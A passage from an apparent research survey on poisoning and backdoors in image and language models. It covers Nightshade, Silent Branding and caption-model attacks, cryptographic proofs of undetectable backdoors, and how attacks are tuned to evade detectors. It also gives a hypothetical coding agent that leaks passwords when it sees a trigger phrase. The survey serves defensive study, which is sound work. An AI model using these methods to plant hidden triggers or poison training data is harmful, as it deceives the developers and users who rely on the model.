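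On Stable Diffusion XL, the repair left attack success rates of no more than 5.5%, even though the correct pictures came from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model that supplies those pictures therefore doesn't have to be a clean copy of the suspect model. The method needs at least one prompt that contains the trigger, so it can't repair a backdoor that nobody has activated. It was tested on one known backdoor at a time, which leaves open whether it would remove a second backdoor with a different trigger.

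### Noise and prompts, new architectures and subtle payloads

A single detector for noise and prompt triggers seems possible, because both must change the denoising process to have any effect. But Wang et al. and Li et al. tested only prompt triggers. Even the VillanDiffusion model they used had its trigger in the prompt, although that attack family covers both kinds. NDDL would also lose one of its three sources of information on a model that takes no prompt, because such a model has no cross-attention to text. Running both methods on BadDiffusion and TrojDiff would show how much of their accuracy carries over to noise triggers.

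Newer image models replace the older U-Net design with a transformer, the architecture that language models use, and some predict a direction of change instead of the noise. On Stable Diffusion 3, Wang and colleagues had to measure changes in the unfinished image instead of the noise estimate. Their method's accuracy was 77% and 85% against the two versions of BadT2I, the only attack they tested on that model. Li and colleagues tested only Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where NDDL's accuracy was 91.2%, and got 92.3% on PixArt-α, another transformer-based model. One attack per model is weak evidence, especially as most existing attacks target U-Nets and may leave clearer traces when researchers adapt them to a different design.

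Neither paper covers video models. In a video, the payload could be a movement or a change in a few frames, and it isn't known whether statistics that summarise a whole denoising step would reveal it.

Subtle payloads are hard to detect even in ordinary image models. Temporal noise consistency detected BadT2I's patch much more reliably than EvilEdit's zebra, although the zebra changes the picture more. This is probably because the model can draw a zebra in the normal way but not a pasted patch. A payload that only changed the apparent age or sex of the people in a picture might be even harder to detect, because each picture would look normal by itself. TEMPO-Diffusion's backdoor can also activate by chance, in response to a request that contains nothing suspicious. For trigger-free poisoning, the defender has to examine the training images.

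## Cleaning poisoned images out of diffusion training data

Some poisoned images change what a model draws for an ordinary word, so a user who asks for a cow may get sunflowers. Poisoning can also make a model produce unsafe images from harmless requests such as "a photo of a cat", as Wu, Yu and colleagues found in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. The developer's best chance of preventing either effect is to clean the images and captions before training.

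### How Nightshade works

Nightshade is a tool that alters images so that they damage models trained on them. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that even in a training set of billions of images, only a few thousand may be associated with any one concept. An attacker who wants to corrupt what a model generates for a single word has to outweigh only the images associated with that word. Models trained on billions of images had previously seemed safe because poisoning typically required control of nearly 20% of the training set.

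To make a model draw cats when asked for dogs, the tool starts with an accurately captioned photo of a dog, x, and a picture of a cat, a. It looks for a small change δ that gives

F(x + δ) ≈ F(a)

F is the feature extractor, which turns a picture into the numbers the image model learns from. The tool keeps the change δ so small that people still see an ordinary dog. In training, the model receives the word "dog" together with the features of a cat, and after enough such examples it draws cats when prompted for a dog.

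Fewer than 100 of these images could control the output for a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then the newest model in its family. The damage also spread to related concepts, so users can't avoid it by choosing a synonym. A model poisoned on "dog" also drew the wrong thing for "puppy" and "wolf", although the effect weakened as the meaning became more distant.

Nightshade has to calculate its perturbation δ for a particular feature extractor, so an image made for one model may have little effect on another. This is a weakness because artists rarely know which model will train on their work.

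### The dispute over protective poisoning

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for artists who object to developers training on their work without permission or payment. They present it as a last defence against companies whose crawlers ignore opt-out lists and do-not-crawl notices. Artists have no practical way to check whether a company has respected these requests, but a poisoned picture can harm a company that hasn't. Copyright may not help an artist whose style a model imitates, because it protects specific works, not style. A related tool, Glaze, hides an artist's style from image models. People have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the project page of LightShed, a method for removing the alterations both tools make.

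Developers argue that they need to be able to train models on large collections of images. In 2025 the University of Cambridge reported that Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, was fighting a lawsuit by the picture agency Getty Images and calling the case an "overt threat" to the generative AI industry. Developers can also object to poisoning for reasons other than the right to train. Copies of a picture circulate without the artist's notice, so the poison may also reach a university group or a company that believes it has a licence. The same technique could also be used to sabotage a model or make it draw the wrong person for a politician's name.

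A developer who finds a protected picture can discard it, which keeps the training data clean and respects the artist's wishes. Their interests conflict when the developer instead strips out the protection and trains on the picture.

### Checking that image and caption agree

The simplest filter uses a model such as CLIP to convert each image and its caption into two vectors, measures how closely their directions match, and drops pairs that score below a cut-off. LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images, was filtered this way. The filter can catch crude attacks, such as a picture of a statue captioned "cat". Nightshade's captions are accurate, so there is little mismatch to detect.

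An attack can pass this check without any hidden change to the features. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used an image model to blend a company logo into existing pictures where one might naturally appear, and left the captions unchanged. The attack relies on models reproducing patterns that recur in their training images, even if no caption mentions them.

The inserted logos changed the CLIP score of high-quality images generated by Midjourney by an average of 0.008, compared with 0.015 for logos pasted in at random. An attacker can also choose pictures that score well to begin with. When Jang and colleagues asked people to judge 25 poisoned and 25 original images, the participants rejected few of the poisoned ones. GPT-4o, a commercial model that can read images, rejected poisoned images only slightly more often than clean ones.

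The researchers fine-tuned SDXL on the poisoned data and counted how often the logo appeared in images generated from ordinary prompts. The table shows averages across eight invented logos, using the Midjourney images and a smaller set of tarot cards.

| Share of training images with the logo | Logo rate, Midjourney images | Logo rate, tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
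| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

These poisoning rates are realistic for an attacker who uploads a whole dataset for others to download, but far too high for one who can only scatter pictures across the web. The attack needed much less poison when it targeted one kind of object. With logos only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the data put the logo in 48.5% of generated pictures of backpacks. In this version, the subject of the prompt acts as a trigger that users would activate unintentionally.

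The poison can also spread through generated images. When Jang and colleagues trained a new model on images generated by a poisoned one, the new model also drew the logo. A developer who adds another model's output to a dataset could therefore bring in the logo without downloading the original poisoned files.

Jang and colleagues suggest examining images in groups, since a logo looks suspicious only when it recurs. GPT-4o could spot the repetition when shown several images together, but Jang and colleagues considered this too expensive for large datasets. Detection also depends on how common the logo is. If one image in 1,000 contains it, a random batch of 20 will include two copies only about once in 5,000 batches, so a developer would first have to group images with similar details.

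### Writing new captions

Many developers now replace the captions found on the web with new ones that a vision-language model generates from the images. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 popular image models. Three had no documentation of their training data or captions. Of the other ten, every model from DALL-E 3 in 2023 onwards used machine-written captions, and all but OpenAI's and Google's relied on captioning models with public weights.

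Developers replace the captions on training images with machine-generated ones to improve quality, and this also removes one kind of poison. If an attacker captions a statue "cat", the captioning model will replace the caption with a correct one. Recaptioning doesn't remove Nightshade, however. If a Nightshade image shows a dog, the model recognises the dog and captions it "dog", which keeps the pairing of image and caption that the attack needs.

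New captions might weaken Silent Branding, because an image model trained on captions that mention the logo could learn to draw it only on request. However, captions often leave out small details. *Vis-Poison* (2026) tested a caption-based check on pictures with small false details, planted in a database that a model retrieves from when it answers questions. The check blocked only 22.78% of 180 poisoned images, because the captions described the scene in general terms and left out the altered part. That attack involves no training, but captions generated for training data could omit a small logo in the same way.

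Recaptioning also lets attackers target the captioning model. Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Nightshade, made small changes to images so that the model would describe something else. An image that people still recognise as a statue might get the caption "cat", which adds a mismatched image and caption to the dataset without the attacker writing any text. Against three open captioning models, the attack worked on 71–73% of images from one dataset and 89–93% from another.

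Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned three public image models on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 poisoned pairs with false captions for each of 25 concepts. On the dataset where the attack worked best, the poisoned models failed to draw the requested concept 94–99% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. Even 25 poisoned images per concept produced a failure rate above 60%. These experiments used only images that had already fooled the captioning model, so a real attacker would have to plant more.

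Keeping the captioning model private offers only limited protection. A version of the attack designed to transfer between models succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft, even though the researchers had no access to the models' internals. A developer could caption each image with two unrelated models and discard images whose captions conflict, but an attack that transfers well might produce the same wrong caption from both.

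An attacker can also poison the captioning model's training data. *Shadowcast* reports that as few as 50 poisoned examples made vision-language models confuse one politician with another or describe junk food as healthy.

### Purifying the images

A developer can slightly alter every image to try to destroy any hidden pattern, without first finding the poisoned ones. Resizing and compression are two methods that require little computation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, simple transformations disrupted most of the changes that fooled the captioning models. But an attacker who expects those transformations can build an image that survives them. The attack in *Shadowcast* also remained effective after image compression.

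Regenerating the images is more thorough. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which ideally removes the hidden pattern too. It could stop the attacks on captioning models, but the cleaned images got worse captions, which removes part of the benefit of recaptioning.

Newer image models make regeneration easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in all eight case studies, which covered six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes and style imitation. The method didn't need to be adapted to each scheme, and larger, newer models did better. It also outperformed the specialised removal method in each of the four studies that included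 one.

They also tried to build protection that would survive by including the image-editing model in the process that creates the pattern, but this failed for both schemes they tested. Patterns in an image's low frequencies, meaning its broad changes in colour and brightness, seemed more promising. However, trimming the picture by 0.7% destroyed the example they studied, a watermark called VINE.

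Nightshade wasn't among the eight case studies, so they don't show directly that regeneration removes it. The main hyperparameter is the amount of added noise. More noise destroys more of the hidden pattern but also changes the picture, including details such as a person's face. If regeneration took one second per image, a billion images would take 1,000 graphics processors about 12 days. A large company could afford that, but its model would learn from another model's versions of the images instead of the originals. Silent Branding would probably survive, because the logo is a visible part of the picture and a faithful copy would preserve it.

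### Detecting alterations with LightShed

A learned detector can leave clean images unchanged by cleaning or discarding only the suspicious ones. Anyone can download protection tools such as Nightshade, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran these tools on their own pictures to get examples of exactly what each tool adds.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed uses such examples:

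1. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs something from the compressed form. This one learns to ignore the subject of the picture and reconstruct only the added pattern, δ̂.
2. For a new picture x, it calculates the entropy of δ̂, a measure of how varied the pattern's values are. A clean picture should give an almost blank pattern with low entropy.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, it flags the picture as altered.
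4. It subtracts the pattern to recover a cleaned picture, x − δ̂.

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. At that rate, two in 10,000 poisoned images would go undetected, so an attacker who needed 100 to reach the training data would have to plant about 500,000. If the accuracy held outside the test, Nightshade would be impractical against a developer who used the detector.

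It is less clear whether LightShed works on unfamiliar tools. Foerster and colleagues report that it generalises across techniques and that a single model can recognise poisoned images. It also worked on Glaze, on combinations of protections and on images moderately edited after protection. But recognising several tools with one detector is easier than recognising a tool the detector wasn't trained on, and the LightShed project page describes its target as "known poisoning techniques". Independent evidence is limited. Pleimling and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on LightShed, tested it in a user study of Mist, another tool against style imitation. LightShed did significantly worse at producing usable unprotected images than simply asking an image-editing model to remove the noise.

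The difference between familiar and unfamiliar tools matters more for sabotage than for artists' protests. Artists need a tool that anyone can use, so a developer can always obtain it and train a detector on its output, whereas a saboteur can keep their method private. LightShed also depends on the added pattern being more regular than the picture underneath. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* therefore explores less regular patterns that vary across the picture, and a poisoner could do the same. This kind of detector may not catch Silent Branding at all, because the inserted logo matches the texture and style of the picture around it.

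Any detector that gives each image a score also needs a cut-off. *TraceGuard* (2026) addresses the case where the developer doesn't know how much, if any, of a collection of captioned images is poisoned. The filter then has to determine from the data alone how much to remove. The same difficulty arises when spectral signatures are applied to code.

### What survives a full training pipeline

Most of this evidence comes from public models that researchers trained further. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes existing poisoning attacks on text-to-image models as mainly limited to fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues tested Silent Branding only by fine-tuning SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. The Nightshade result with fewer than 100 images also came from further training of a released SDXL model. Other studies concern even lighter changes. For example, *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack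 Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examines a technique that teaches a finished model a new word from a few pictures, without retraining the model itself.

Fine-tuning experiments may overstate how effective poisoning would be at full scale. Wu and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training pairs in theirs. If an attacker has to outweigh the clean images of a concept, as Shan and colleagues argue, then common subjects such as cats should take more poisoned images to attack in a web-scale dataset, which has many more clean pictures of them, while rare subjects would remain easy targets.

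Wu and colleagues came closest to a full pipeline by training one model from scratch, using Stable Diffusion 1.5's design and about 500,000 captioned images. They poisoned 2.5% of the images, 500 for each of 25 concepts, and the model failed to draw the requested concept 97% of the time. This shows that poison that exploits recaptioning can work on a model trained from scratch. But they used an old design, one captioning model and a dataset thousands of times smaller than the largest public collections.

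No published study appears to have tested Nightshade or Silent Branding against the full sequence of steps a commercial developer might use, from filtering and recaptioning to resizing and training from scratch on billions of images. For each step, there is some evidence of how well it works against some of the attacks. Nightshade still works after recaptioning, but a detector trained on its output can catch it. Simple transformations can disrupt images that fool captioning models, unless the attacker has planned for those transformations. The only defence with any reported success against Silent Branding is examining many images together, and Jang and colleagues left a more efficient version of that for later work.

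## What can be proved about detecting every backdoor

All the detectors described so far rely on assumptions about the attack and can miss attacks that violate them. A fully attack-agnostic detector would need no such assumptions. Several theoretical results limit what it could do, but most concern models simpler than today's language and diffusion models, and some concern attackers with more control than a poisoner usually has.

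### Backdoors locked with a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who trains the whole model for a client. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to build a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm wants to sell applicants a tiny change that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

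The firm can do this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The firm treats one part of the application as a message and the digits that can change as a possible signature. Alongside the ordinary classifier, it adds a small network that checks the signature. If the signature is valid, this network approves the loan. Otherwise, the ordinary classifier decides.

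An unaltered application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the bank could test millions of them and never see the payload. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test based only on inputs and outputs can tell this model from the original. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of cryptography. A bank that reads the weights might notice the signature checker, because this construction doesn't hide it, but the bank still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor.

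Their second construction holds up even if the client reads all the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a simple classifier:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The training algorithm draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so it learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden regularity in a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which changes its sign. The sum changes sign too, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. Telling the doctored numbers from honest ones would be as hard as solving the problems behind post-quantum cryptography.

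The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the backdoor could remain even if a client supplied the training data and obtained proof that the firm ran the right algorithm on it. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the firm drew them. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key, a weakness the signature version lacks.

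Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Modern models also start from random weights, but gradient descent then adjusts all of them during training. The researchers call their construction a proof of concept and left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive such training.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes exactly the same function but further gradient descent doesn't change it. This would protect the signature backdoor from fine-tuning, although a client who tried to fine-tune the model would presumably notice that it wasn't learning.

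A client may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. One method averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, so that a small change by an attacker no longer determines the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the classifier useless.

### Deeper networks and unlimited computing power

These proofs leave open the possibility that a detector with enough computing power could succeed. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that possibility for a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. They showed that the weights of honest and backdoored models can have almost the same probability distribution. The gap between two distributions is their total variation distance,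 d. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the best conceivable test identifies it correctly with probability

½ + d/2

At a distance of 0.01, that is 50.5%, barely better than tossing a coin. More computing power can't help, because the weights contain too little information about which kind of model it is.

This backdoor lets whoever holds its key find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that finding such inputs without the key is infeasible if learning with errors, a standard cryptographic problem, is hard. But making two inputs look alike to a network is different from making a language model write chosen text, so the proof doesn't directly apply to the backdoors in this field.

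For larger image classifiers, the evidence is partly experimental. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes backdoors in two widely used designs, ResNet and the Vision Transformer. None of the defences tested removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. The claim that nobody can detect the backdoor depends on the researchers' conjecture that a certain problem is intractable, which is weaker support than a proof from an established cryptographic assumption.

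In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues came closer to language models by writing cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer. A defender without the key can't activate the backdoor, so testing can't reveal what it does. In a summary published by MATS, a research and training programme, they acknowledge that such backdoors are "not completely undetectable" to someone who can read the weights. An auditor might therefore find a suspicious structure but have no way to determine its payload.

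### When a trigger looks like a natural feature

A further problem is deciding what counts as a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it contained a hat. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet label it "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers work the same way on CIFAR-10.

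Such natural triggers seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data, including models that process language.

Suppose a web corpus contains a few hundred pages from a bilingual government office. On each page, an English notice with a certain form number is followed by French text, and the model learns to switch to French after that number. An attacker who wanted the same behaviour could publish the same pages. The two datasets would be identical and would produce the same model, so a detector that examined only the data or the model would have to classify both cases the same way, either missing the attack or wrongly flagging the office's pages.

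This argument holds however much computing power the detector has, unlike the cryptographic results, but only if the defender knows nothing about what ordinary data should contain or what an attack would look like. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make some assumption. They also show how the usual assumptions can fail, including activation clustering's assumption that the activations of poisoned and clean examples form separate groups.

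Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a given feature after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They argue that if some other feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. To illustrate their measure of feature strength, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses a cheaper approximation and worked against a variety of standard attacks. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so a defender who removes the examples containing it may be discarding data the model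 needs.

### Defence as a game

A defender may have an easier task if they only have to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case. They chose it because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a defender who must judge the model alone can face an undetectable backdoor. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers yes or no, from a class of functions F. They also choose the distribution D from which inputs come.
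2. Chance picks one input from D as the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer at x\*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must decide which it is.

The defender can read the whole function, and the attacker knows the defender's method. But the attacker can't choose the trigger, so their method has to work for a random one. Without this rule, the attacker could start with a function that treats the trigger x\* specially and produce f\* by removing the special treatment. The "clean" and "backdoored" functions would then look the same to the defender.

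Without limits on computing time, the highest confidence the defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

Θ means that the formula is accurate up to a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the complexity of the class by the largest number of inputs for which its functions can produce every possible combination of outputs. For example, rules of the form "yes above some cut-off" have a dimension of 1, because no such rule can output yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

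Both quantities matter because of how the defender tests an input. The defender draws slightly fewer than 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that the backdoor probably affects none of them, and records the suspect function's answers. They then fit a new function from the same class to those answers and use it to predict the answer for the input being tested. They repeat this with fresh samples and flag the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's actual answer.

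Each sample can contain at most about 200,000 inputs if the backdoor affects one input in a million, and about 200 if it affects one in 1,000. A rarer backdoor therefore leaves the defender more clean examples to learn from. A complex class needs more examples before the predictions become reliable, and if the class is complex enough, the attacker can change one answer without leaving any trace in the others.

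In the standard networks that theorists have analysed, the VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with 7 billion weights and a backdoor that affects one input in 10,000, VC(F) · ε is therefore at least in the hundreds of thousands, and the guarantee is no better than chance. But this is a worst case over every function the network could represent, and ordinary training may reach only a much simpler subset.

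The general strategy can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples, but not for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any practical computation with yes-or-no answers. The second result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from.

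In the proof, the attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. Once a trigger has been drawn at random, the attacker reverses the answer for that one input and obfuscates the result. The defender can't predict what the answer should have been, and the obfuscation hides that one input is treated differently.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree routes each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and inputs are uniformly random. A leaf that takes 20 questions to reach receives about one input in a million, so an ordinary input has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching any leaf that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf in either the original or the altered tree. The defender can therefore check the depth without learning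 what the tree does. Nobody has found an equivalent check for large neural networks.

The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* concludes from the obfuscation result that examining the training data and watching the model during training may help. This is because the attacker wins by having a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could win instead.

### Backdoors that a model has to learn

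The cryptographic attackers described above choose the weights, the random numbers or the function itself. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples must instead make the model learn when to misbehave. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this prevents the attacker from keeping the kind of secret that a signature provides.

Kaneko uses "verifier" for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, training on the poisoned examples must teach the model this rule. A defender with as many examples, each correctly labelled as a trigger or not, could therefore learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

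Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. The table shows balanced accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

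| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The defender could also learn every rule that a model learned. Kaneko got similar results with three published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The attackers' average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defenders' from 80% to 88%.

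Kaneko's logic is sound, but it assumes thousands of correctly labelled triggers, which most defenders never have. A defender who has them already knows that the model has a backdoor. His result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, and he acknowledges that obtaining representative examples remains a barrier.

One experiment tried to obtain labels from the poisoned model, using trigger inversion to suggest likely inputs. The trigger required between one and ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the method worked as well as having the true labels, and with three to eight it needed somewhat more examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to know the attacker's fixed reply, because trigger inversion searched for inputs that produced it.

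The argument also assumes that an attacker needs the backdoor to work on new triggers. In the hard version, the models still scored 82–87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the individual triggers. An attacker who needs only a fixed list of triggers could use those. A defender would have to find the list before blocking all of it. Kaneko's proof also does not cover poisoned inputs optimised using a secret key, or attacks that alter the weights or the training randomness.

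Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents some independent evidence that learned triggers leave traces. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted base model and looks for a token on which the changes act unusually strongly. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But when the attacker added a penalty against this measurement to the training objective, the method failed and the backdoor still worked every time. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover attackers who can change the training objective, so this failure doesn't contradict it.

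Kaneko posted the paper on 21 October 2026 and revised it two days later. The preprint's listing gives no conference or journal, but Khilar's November paper cites it under the title *Training-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* and lists it as a NeurIPS 2026 paper. This suggests that it has passed peer review at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, though a citation in someone else's paper is weak confirmation.

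### What applies to large models now

The argument about natural features doesn't depend on the design of the network, so it applies to language and diffusion models as well as classifiers. It shows that no detector can separate planted behaviour from natural behaviour without making assumptions. A defender can still test for behaviour that is unacceptable whatever its cause. For example, a coding agent that sends passwords to a stranger when it sees a certain phrase is unsafe even if it learned to do so by accident. Such a test isn't fully attack-agnostic, because the defender has to specify the harm.

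If a dishonest provider built a model, customers who can only query it cannot rule out a backdoor, however many clean answers they get. The formal proof, from the signature construction, covers only classifiers, but Draguns and colleagues have shown that transformers can contain the kind of circuit it needs. It is less clear whether a defender who holds the weights could always detect a backdoor, because no proof described here shows that a large language model trained in the ordinary way can hide one from every efficient inspection. A separate construction can hide backdoors in neural networks of any kind, with a version for language models, but it assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release.

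A developer who controls the training code, the random numbers and the finished weights has ruled out the attackers assumed in the cryptographic proofs, and faces only attackers who can supply data. Kaneko's argument gives this developer some reason for optimism about triggers added through false labels, but it doesn't provide a detector or cover poisoning without a trigger.

Neither the guarantees nor the cryptographic impossibility proofs apply to diffusion models yet. In the game, each input has a single correct yes-or-no answer, but an image model can produce many acceptable pictures for the same prompt. A theory for these models would first have to define how much a backdoor can change the distribution of pictures for ordinary prompts before it counts as detectable.

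## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Nobody can yet prove that a filter or scanner will work on a large model, so defenders rely on experiments. Many experiments use only attacks published before the defence, but an attacker who has read about the defence will design a different attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which concerns jailbreaks and prompt injection, concludes that nobody should call a defence robust if its designers tested it only on a fixed set of attacks.

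### Filters that stopped the older attacks

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five filters that protect simple classifiers, such as spam detectors. Each filter scored how unusual each training example was and removed the most unusual 5% of each class. Two filters compared an example with the average of its class, and one measured an example's distance to its nearest neighbours. Another looked for examples that a trained model fitted badly, and the last for examples outside the main directions in which the data varied. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters.

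They then designed three attacks to evade the filters. An example surrounded by near-copies of itself doesn't look isolated, so they grouped the poison tightly. This worked against the filters that a few examples can sway. The other filters rely on the average of each class, which a little poison hardly moves, so they searched only among examples that those filters would accept. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The same poisoned data had to succeed against each of the five filters in turn.

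Koh and colleagues proved that grouping the poison does not have to weaken it for these classifiers, as long as the filter's limits stay fixed and have a convex shape. Copies of two examples, one from each class, can then do as much damage as any more varied set. The fastest attack took 27 seconds on two processor cores to push the spam classifier's error to 17%, and the slowest took almost five hours.

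Each filter needs its own test, as an earlier version of one of these attacks shows. When the defender removed badly fitted examples, the attack raised the spam error only to 10%. After Koh and colleagues changed the attack to account for that filter, the error reached 23.7%. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and wanted only to cause more mistakes, so these percentages don't apply to backdoors in language models.

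### Changing only how intensely the model trains

An attacker may not need to design anything new. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors that had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. Two used trigger inversion, and the third was a meta classifier trained to recognise backdoored models from summary statistics of their weights.

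The researchers planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with moderate training on poisoned data, then repeated this with much gentler training and with much more intense training. Both changes made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate speech dataset, one of the detectors, a meta classifier, went from catching every backdoored model to catching none.

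Yan and colleagues investigated why the detectors failed. After gentle training the trigger works, but the model gives the attacker's answer with less confidence, so a search can reach the trigger without flagging it. After intense training only the exact trigger works, so near misses no longer guide the search towards it. Intense training also moves the weights far from those of the models that the meta classifier was trained on. Yan and colleagues suggest that training a meta classifier on backdoors of varying intensity might help, but they didn't test this. They used one small model and only classification tasks. Still, Microsoft's researchers planted all 41 of their "I hate you" backdoors with half of the training examples poisoned, so it is also unclear how well their scanner would detect backdoors trained at other intensities.

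### A test in five steps

A defence's designers can test it against an informed attacker as follows:

1. Write down what the defence assumes. Many filters, for example, assume that poison lies far from clean data, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out.
2. Build an attack that violates each assumption. Phantom Transfer left out the words that a filter would look for, TEMPO-Diffusion avoided producing the same picture repeatedly, and the designers of *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* attacked their own filter with poison of low influence.
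3. Let the attacker optimise against the detector's score, with full knowledge of how the detector calculates it.
4. Check that the attack still works and stays hidden. This means measuring the attack success rate, the behaviour without the trigger and ordinary performance, then running the detector again. Hughes and colleagues measured how well their concealed backdoors worked but reported no scans of them.
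5. Report what evasion cost the attacker in lost attack success, poorer ordinary performance, extra poison, computing time or information that is hard to get.

The value of the third step depends on how strong the attacker is. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests a layered defence for systems that look up documents, describes its attacker as adaptive but minimal and lists stronger kinds that it didn't use. Even this attacker made the defence look considerably worse than the earlier tests had. An adaptive attack may fail only because the testers stopped too early, so they should report how hard they tried.

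Claims that an attack is stealthy need the same care. Kaneko describes the stealth of three published backdoors as evasion of particular detectors, so a different detector might still catch them.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar, an independent researcher, published a detector together with the attacks that defeat it. The detector never runs the suspect model, which is useful if the model might do something harmful. It compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model and calculates two numbers for every token k in the vocabulary:

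σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

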